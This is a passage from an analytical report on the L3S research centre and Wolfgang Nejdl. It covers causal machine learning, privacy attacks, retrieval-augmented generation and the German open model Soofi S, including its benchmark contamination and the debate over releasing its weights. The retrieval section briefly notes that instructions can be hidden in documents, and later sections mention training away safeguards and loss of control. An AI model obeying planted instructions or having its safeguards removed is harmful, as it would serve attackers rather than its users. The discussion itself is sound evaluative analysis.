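Rᵉ is the average error in environment e. Because this is hard to compute, Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the slope ∇_w taken at w = 1

The penalty is zero if slightly rescaling the predictions would not reduce the error in any environment. The number λ sets how much weight this stability gets relative to accuracy.

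An example from the same paper shows why causes are stable predictors. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The noise in Y has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A regression that predicts Y from X₁ alone gives X₁ a weight of 1 in both environments. A regression on both variables gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, and gives X₁ hardly any. The second regression is more accurate until something interferes with X₂. Its errors can then grow without limit.

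Nejdl told his audience that the method makes causal models possible without anyone supplying causal knowledge, and that it had made image classifiers more robust. Two papers from 2020 had already cast doubt on that.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that in a linear setting the method finds the right predictor if there are more training environments than unstable features. Otherwise, it relies on the unstable features. Data from ten hospitals would not be enough if 50 features varied between hospitals, for example, and in complex data the unstable features usually far outnumber the environments. They also showed that, in the non-linear case, a predictor can look almost perfect on the method's objective and still behave like an ordinary model on data that differ enough from the training data, with accuracy falling almost to zero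 if the unstable correlations reverse.

The other result was experimental. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets, using three methods of choosing the final model. Ordinary training, carefully done, matched the state of the art throughout. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had also written the original paper on invariant risk minimization with two others, so the result did not come from a rival group.

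These results show that it is hard to find causes merely by looking for stable predictors, but causes may still be more stable than other predictors.

### Privacy, safety and accountability

The privacy methods in the review have a similar basis. Most of them defend against membership inference attacks, which reveal whose records are in the training data. Nejdl had studied these attacks in 2021. Models often make smaller errors on records they were trained on, and Yeom and colleagues described an attack that exploits this. If B is the largest possible error, the attacker guesses "member" with probability 1 − error/B. With B = 2, the attacker guesses "member" 95 percent of the time when the error is 0.1, but only 50 percent of the time when it is 1. The attack works better the more a model has overfitted, meaning that it has learned peculiarities of its training data.

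A model that relies on causes should overfit less. Francis and colleagues applied invariant risk minimization to federated learning, where organisations keep their own data, and found that the resulting models resisted such attacks better than models trained with the standard procedure. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether the features found this way are really causal. The protection may come only from reduced overfitting, which other techniques can also achieve.

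For safety and accountability, researchers use causal methods to assess AI systems rather than improve them. Ibrahim and colleagues, for instance, proposed a way to trace a particular failure to its root cause, so that engineers can fix the fault and others can assign blame. The evidence here is thinner, partly because there is no agreed definition of the "impact" that an assessment should measure.

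The dimensions can also conflict. Ganguly and colleagues cite work by Shokri and colleagues showing that some explanations of a model's output leak information about individuals in its training data. Counterfactual explanations, which show what would have changed a decision, can help people manipulate the system.

### Where the graph comes from

The main objection to Nejdl's programme is that people seldom know the causal graph, and data alone cannot confirm it. In a chain from X through Y to Z, the same chain reversed, and a fork with Y as the common cause, X and Z are associated until Y is held fixed. Without further assumptions, observing more cases does not reveal which of the three is true. Similarly, nobody could tell from the drug table whether doctors had also favoured patients with more help at home. If they had, the 70 percent estimate would be wrong.

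Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They note that some fairness measures are unusable because the causal quantities they require cannot be determined from the available data. They also warn that in medicine there is often no true graph for checking the relations an algorithm has discovered, which leads to "over-trusting the data". They reply that researchers should work closely with clinicians and other experts and build in what those experts know.

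The reply is reasonable for medicine, where experiments and physiology have already established many of the causal relations. Richens and colleagues made automated diagnosis more accurate by applying counterfactual reasoning to a network of known links between diseases. A complete causal graph is not always necessary. Kyono and van der Schaar used partial causal knowledge to select, from several trained models, the one whose predictions best fit the known relations. Models selected this way performed better on unfamiliar data.

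The argument is much less convincing for images and text. Arjovsky and colleagues call a causal graph over observed variables "an awkward assumption" when the variables are pixels, and no expert can draw one. Ganguly and colleagues report that all the causal research on fairness they found dealt with classification, and they leave language models to future work. Probably the best argument for drawing an uncertain graph is that it exposes the assumptions to criticism. The dispute over Berkeley, for example, becomes much clearer once the arrow from gender to department is drawn.

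### Fed-FUEL and TransLIME

Nejdl's later papers show how far he followed his own advice. In November 2025, he published Fed-FUEL, a method for fair federated learning, with Maryam Badar and three others. The paper won a best-publication award at the centre. According to L3S's *Fed-FUEL Strengthens Fairness in Federated Learning*, the method changes the data before training and works with any learning algorithm. It builds on SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of a rare class by blending similar real ones.

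The method aims for balanced accuracy as well as fairness. If 95 percent of borrowers repay their loans, a model that approves everyone is 95 percent accurate but useless. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on each class. This model is right about 100 percent of the borrowers who repay and 0 percent of those who do not, so its balanced accuracy is 50 percent.

Fed-FUEL fits the demand in the lecture to act before a model is finished. Badar, Nejdl and two of the same colleagues had taken that position in 2024 with an earlier method, FairTrade. L3S's *equal opportunities in federated learning* reports their view that fairness must be part of a system from the outset and that adjusting the results afterwards is not enough. Fed-FUEL makes only limited use of causality. Users can choose among several definitions of fairness, most of them statistical. One definition, FACE, is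 causal and tests whether the average outcome would change if people's protected attribute were different.

Some critics in the wider field think a better choice of measure would not be enough. In *Fairness in Federated Learning*, Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025) object to interventions that target one stage of a system's life and neglect the stages before and after it. They want researchers to start from the harms that particular people risk. A causal graph could help with that, but only if it included the institutions around the model as well as the columns in its data.

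*TransLIME* (Raza, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which has Nejdl as last author, is harder to reconcile with the lecture. It extends LIME, a popular method for explaining single predictions. To explain why a model rejected a loan application, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula might show that income counted for more than age. When the model has little training data, its predictions for the altered copies can be wrong, which makes the explanations unreliable. TransLIME improves them by using representative explanations from a related field with more data.

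TransLIME gives post-hoc explanations of a finished model, the approach Nejdl had called less useful in 2023. His objection was strongest for images, where a model can depend on patterns no one can see. It applies less to TransLIME, which works on tables, whose columns usually have meanings that people understand. But even a faithful LIME explanation shows only what the model used. If the model relies on a postcode because it correlates with repayment, LIME will show that the postcode mattered, but not whether moving house would make anyone more likely to repay.

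TransLIME may also reflect the interests of Nejdl's four co-authors more than his own. All four are at Murdoch University in Australia, and they wrote a related paper, *ITL-LIME* (Raza, Wang and colleagues, 2025), with Marco Fisichella of L3S but without Nejdl.

None of the 2025 and 2026 titles in Nejdl's publication list mentions causality. Titles are weak evidence, since the title of Fed-FUEL does not mention its causal option either, but most of these papers are about other topics, such as clinical prediction and language technology for Tigrinya. L3S's description of the field, *Trustworthy AI*, presents the problem as one of bias and discrimination and does not mention causal models.

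## The L3S Strategy 2030 and the Soofi language model

In May 2025, eight months before handing over as executive director, Nejdl and nine colleagues signed a strategy for the centre up to 2030. In it, L3S makes three commitments:

- accountability and responsibility, which means removing bias, explaining results, protecting models against attack and finding ways to certify them, with the EU's AI Act as the legal standard
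- human-AI interaction, including design methods that let people from a field such as medicine influence how a system behaves
- foundations of AI, above all foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks) for medicine, cybersecurity and energy-efficient computing

The second commitment contains the centre's idea of human-centred AI, technology that should "augment, rather than replace" human decisions. This is clear enough when a doctor reads a suggested diagnosis and then decides, but much less clear for AI agents, which act on their own over many steps. The same strategy lists "fully autonomous systems managing complex operations" among the long-term possibilities, and L3S expects AI to design experiments and even carry them out. Scientists are to keep "ultimate control", but L3S does not specify which decisions that covers, which could range from approving every experiment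 to only choosing the goal.

### Answering from documents

For accountability, L3S relies partly on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from documents fetched for the question. L3S classes this as hybrid AI, its term for systems that combine neural networks with explicit knowledge or logical rules. Half of the method is a search engine, so it suits a centre that spent years on information retrieval. A typical system works like this:

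1. It cuts the documents into passages and turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. It turns the question into a vector q in the same way and scores each passage d by the angle between the two: similarity = q·d ÷ (‖q‖ ‖d‖).
3. It gives the language model the question together with the few passages that score highest.
4. The model writes an answer, ideally naming the passage behind each claim.

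If a nurse asks for the hospital's maximum dose of a drug, a language model on its own answers from its training data, which may reflect another country's rules or outdated guidance. With retrieval, it can answer from the hospital's own guideline, and the nurse can open the page to check. When the guideline changes, the hospital replaces one document instead of retraining the model. Retrieval is therefore good at preventing errors that come from missing or outdated knowledge, and it makes other errors easier to catch.

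It does not prevent all of them. The search may return last year's guideline, a problem with dated versions that ALEXANDRIA also faced. The guideline may be wrong. The model may state the adult dose for a child, or fill a gap from memory and cite a passage that doesn't support the claim. If the system fetches only five passages, it will usually fail to answer questions about the whole collection, such as how many guidelines mention the drug. Anyone who can add a document to the collection can also hide instructions to the model in it.

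If the search finds the right passage for 90 questions out of 100 and the model uses it correctly 95 percent of the time, about 86 answers will be both right and properly sourced. A perfect language model would raise that only to 90. A citation also doesn't show why the model preferred one passage to another, or who is responsible if nobody opened the cited page. The method supports accountability only where someone has the time and duty to check the citations.

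### Sixth place, by one measure

L3S wants to be one of the top five AI research centres in Germany by 2030. It compares itself with eight others, including the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), the Munich Center for Machine Learning and the Tübingen AI Center. It says it ranks sixth, with 3.77 publications per member in top-tier venues between 2020 and 2024.

L3S chose this measure itself, and the strategy gives neither the other centres' figures nor the rule for counting members. The figure would mean about 113 papers in five years if L3S counted 30 members, but about 754 if it counted 200 researchers. If only professors count as members, each gets credit for a whole group's work, which favours centres with few professors and large groups.

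The plan for moving up the ranking is also poorly suited to a per-member average. L3S intends to create more AI professorships, but new members raise the average only if they publish more than the current average. Five newcomers with three top papers each would lower the average of a 30-member centre from 3.77 to 3.66. They would help if the ranking used total output, but that measure favours larger centres.

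L3S points out that it has less money than the national AI competence centres, so sixth place would be a respectable result if the comparison is sound. Outsiders can't check the comparison because they don't have the rivals' numbers. The strategy's other numerical target, at least 30 percent women at every academic level, is far easier to check.

### CAIMed and SisWiss

Of L3S's projects, the Lower Saxony Center for AI and Causal Methods in Medicine (CAIMed) comes closest to testing Nejdl's argument for causal models. L3S leads it, with Hannover Medical School, the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research and Göttingen's university and medical centre as partners. The state of Lower Saxony and the Volkswagen Foundation fund it. The partners want to combine clinical records, images and genetic data to improve the prevention, diagnosis and treatment of cancer, cardiovascular disease and infections.

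Neural networks are to handle the raw data, while symbolic and causal representations connect the results to published medical knowledge. The medical school can supply the expert knowledge that a causal graph needs. The strategy calls CAIMed a recent centre and describes its aims and organisation, but reports no clinical results.

SisWiss addresses the commitment to certification. L3S's *Prof. Dr. techn. Wolfgang Nejdl* lists it among Nejdl's current projects and describes it in one sentence as combining theoretical approaches to certifying a language model with concrete security tests.

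Tests and theoretical guarantees are both useful. A test can show that a model has a weakness, but not that it has none. If 3,000 randomly chosen attacks all fail, the true success rate is below about 0.1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. At a million such attempts a day, that still allows up to 1,000 successes. Attackers also don't choose at random, and they repeat whatever works. A theoretical guarantee could cover a whole class of attacks, including ones nobody has tried, but such guarantees are hard to obtain for large language models. They also apply to only one version of a model, so further training could invalidate them.

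### Nejdl's case for open European models

In January 2026 WIRED quoted Nejdl in an article on Europe's attempts to build its own AI. According to L3S's *Europe’s Path to Digital Sovereignty*, he argued that European groups could gain a significant advantage over big technology companies' closed systems by developing and publishing their models openly. "You are multiplying the power of these models," he said. The idea is that each group can build on what the others release, while a closed company can draw only on its own staff.

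Nejdl's argument was about how to compete, but L3S connects it to digital sovereignty, the ability of a state or region to use key technology without depending on foreign suppliers. The WIRED article also included an opposing view, that sovereignty means the freedom to choose suppliers, so Europe doesn't need its own version of everything as long as it can switch providers.

That June, according to Ermisch (2026) in *AI made in Germany*, a US authority blocked access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 overnight, and companies outside the United States lost the model. Jörg Bienert, whose association coordinates the project that Nejdl was promoting, called this a wake-up call. Both sides could cite the event in their favour. A company with a second supplier could have switched, which supports the case for choice. But if every good alternative is also American, the US government can block them all,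 so the freedom to choose requires at least one capable model that it cannot block.

### Soofi S

The project is called Soofi, short for Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models. The KI Bundesverband, Germany's AI industry association, coordinates it, and the federal economics ministry contributed about 20 million euros. L3S described a plan to build an open language model with around 100 billion parameters, the numbers set during training.

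The first result, Soofi S, announced in June 2026, is smaller, with 31.6 billion parameters. It was trained on about 27 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A larger model, Soofi L, was already in training in July, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). In September, however, Ermisch wrote that the consortium would turn to larger models if the project continued.

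The technical report *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, a mixture-of-experts model designed to run with less computation. In 23 of its 52 layers, a router selects six of 128 small sub-networks, called experts, for each token, and two more experts are always active. About 3.2 billion parameters are active at a time, so the model needs about as much computation as one a tenth of its size. All 31.6 billion parameters must still be in memory, which takes about 63 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each.

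Soofi S also saves memory and time on long texts. An ordinary language model stores data about every earlier token and reads it all again for each new one, so it slows down as the text grows. Soofi S does this in only six layers. Another 23 use the Mamba-2 method, which compresses everything so far into a summary of fixed size. The stored data takes up about 6 kilobytes per token, or some 240 megabytes for a text of 40,000 tokens. The conventional models that Droste and colleagues compared need 11 to 53 times as much. Processing 32 such texts at once on one graphics processor, Soofi S produced about 4,800 tokens a second, nine times as many as the French model Ministral 3 14B.

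Critics objected that the consortium had trained too small a model for too long. A well-known rule from Google DeepMind recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter, whereas Soofi S was trained on more than 800, or over 8,000 per active parameter. Michael Fromm, one of the technical leads, replied that the rule does not apply to mixtures of experts. A simpler defence is that the rule gives the best model for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running it afterwards. Extra training can be worth the cost for a model that many companies are supposed to run themselves.

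"Sovereign" refers to where and by whom the model was trained, not to independence from American technology. The training ran in Deutsche Telekom's data centre in Munich, but on Nvidia processors, with Nvidia's training software and an unmodified Nvidia design called Nemotron 3 Nano. Three Nvidia collections of web text made up about half of the data pool for the first and longest phase. The consortium can keep using the published design and downloaded data even if US policy changes, but the processors would be harder to replace. Reusing Nvidia's technology and data for about 20 million euros of federal money is also a fair example of the multiplication Nejdl described.

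### How good it is

The consortium's own contribution lay mainly in the data. German made up 7.2 percent of the pool in the first phase and 15.3 percent in the second, compared with about 5 percent for all languages other than English in Nvidia's recipe. The German material includes 193 million licensed newspaper and trade-press articles. Droste and colleagues tested Soofi S against 15 other open models, all of them base models, which continue a text and have not yet been turned into assistants. These are some of the scores, in percent:

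| Model | English average | German average | Coding tasks in German | Newer coding test (LBPP) | Competition maths in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soofi S | 77.3 | 85.3 | 84.2 | 31.0 | 56.0 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 75.8 | 74.7 | 70.8 | 32.1 | 48.5 |
| Apertus 70B | 71.1 | 79.4 | 50.9 | 6.4 | 29.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 76.7 | 80.7 | 79.9 | 38.1 | 58.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.0 | 85.1 | 75.6 | 22.4 | 65.6 |
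| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 81.3 | 87.6 | 79.0 | 32.4 | 76.5 |

Soofi S has higher averages than Olmo, from the United States, and Apertus, from Switzerland, its main rivals among models whose makers also disclose their training data. It does not beat Alibaba's Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download and run its trained parameters. Like Soofi S, Qwen3.5 activates about 3 billion parameters at a time. The comparison with Nemotron is the most informative because the two models have identical designs. The consortium's data recipe raised the German score by 4.6 points without lowering the English average.

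The coding results call for some caution because Soofi S leads on familiar tests but falls behind Nemotron, Qwen and Olmo on LBPP, a benchmark designed to avoid problems that models may have seen in training. The training data also included rephrased practice questions from 25 standard benchmarks. Other developers do something similar, but training on such questions makes a high score weaker evidence of general ability.

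Test settings can matter even more. On one English mathematics test, Soofi S first scored 9.8 percent because the software cut off its answers before the model reached a result. With a longer limit, it scored 79.4 percent. The Decoder also reports that the model is weak at handling long texts. When Soofi S had to pick out the most frequent words from more than 32,000 tokens, its hit rate fell to about 3 percent, while Nemotron's was at least 60 percent.

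Soofi S, which L3S helped to make, trails the larger models on factual questions. Droste and colleagues expect retrieval-augmented generation, the method L3S favours, to close the gap, but they have not yet shown that it works.

L3S had a small part in building Soofi S. The report lists Nejdl and his colleague Simon Gottschalk among the advisers, under mentoring, programme management and strategy. Its acknowledgements include two other L3S employees, Miroslav Shaltev and Oleh Astappiev, who operated a cluster of ordinary processors. The report names no one from L3S in the core team, among the technical leads or among those who designed, trained or evaluated the model. It covers only the first stage of training, so L3S may have done more in the later work on assistants.

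### What anyone can download

The name promises open source, but by the autumn of 2026 the consortium had kept that promise only in part:

- **Data:** The report lists every source and its share. About 99 percent of the mixture is publicly obtainable, and the exception is the licensed press archive.
- **Code:** The model's page on the sharing platform Hugging Face links to public repositories for the training and evaluation code.
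- **Weights:** On the same page, Soofi called the model a closed beta for selected partners and "not an open release", and promised a permissive licence for the final version.

The public radio station Deutschlandfunk reported on 29 July in *Deutscher KI-Chatbot "Soofi" soll bald an den Start gehen* (2026) that a Soofi chatbot would go online within weeks. On 7 September Ermisch described the weights as publicly accessible, but also quoted Bienert as saying that the consortium was still preparing the general release. It is unclear whether that release had happened by December.

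The German company Aleph Alpha released its model first. Kolibri, published on 3 October, is a German and English mixture-of-experts model with 78 billion parameters. Its weights are free to download under the Apache 2.0 licence (Kumar, 2026, *Aleph Alpha Kolibri*).

The delay also limits the cooperation that Nejdl hoped for. According to Fraunhofer's *Soofi*, the developers can accept feedback from the open-source community only after the tests with industry partners.

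### Openness and safety

Shortly after the report came out, people outside the consortium examined the published data and found rephrased questions from GPQA, a difficult science test on which the consortium had reported good results. The developers had selected data by its label, and GPQA's only set of questions is labelled "train". The model's score on the hardest part of the test had climbed from 32.3 to 43.4 percent during training, too gradually to look suspicious. The consortium confirmed the mistake, found three more affected tests, removed GPQA from its results and recalculated the averages for every model.

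Nicolas Flores-Herr of Fraunhofer, one of the project's advisers, rightly took this as evidence that openness works. However, the outsiders found the fault in the data, not in the weights, and a developer could publish its data and code for inspection while keeping control of the model. Releasing the weights has other benefits. Companies can run the model without sending documents abroad, no supplier can cut them off, and researchers can study its inner workings.

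The drawback is that nobody can recall weights once people have copied them. The consortium could correct its dataset and its report, but the GPQA questions had already shaped the trained model. If someone discovered a dangerous ability in the model, releasing a corrected version would not change the copies already in circulation. Users can also train away any safeguards. The base version of Soofi S has none, since the Soofi consortium says the model has not been aligned or safety-tuned and leaves guardrails to those who build on it.

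Releasing Soofi S would probably add little danger. Qwen3.5 is already available to download and scores higher on both averages, so withholding Soofi S would do little to stop someone with bad intentions. That argument becomes weaker with each larger model, and would fail for one that was ahead of everything else available. The closed beta gives the consortium time to look for problems, but this helps only if the consortium tests for misuse as well as usefulness to industry.

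The strategy does not address loss of control, meaning AI that people can no longer correct or stop, or catastrophic misuse, such as help with making biological weapons. It comes closest when it mentions attacks on AI systems, safety concerns about agents and the control that scientists should keep. L3S plans to develop biological foundation models and lists difficulties such as data access, cost and regulation, but not the models' possible use to cause harm. Nejdl does not discuss either risk in any interview found for this report.
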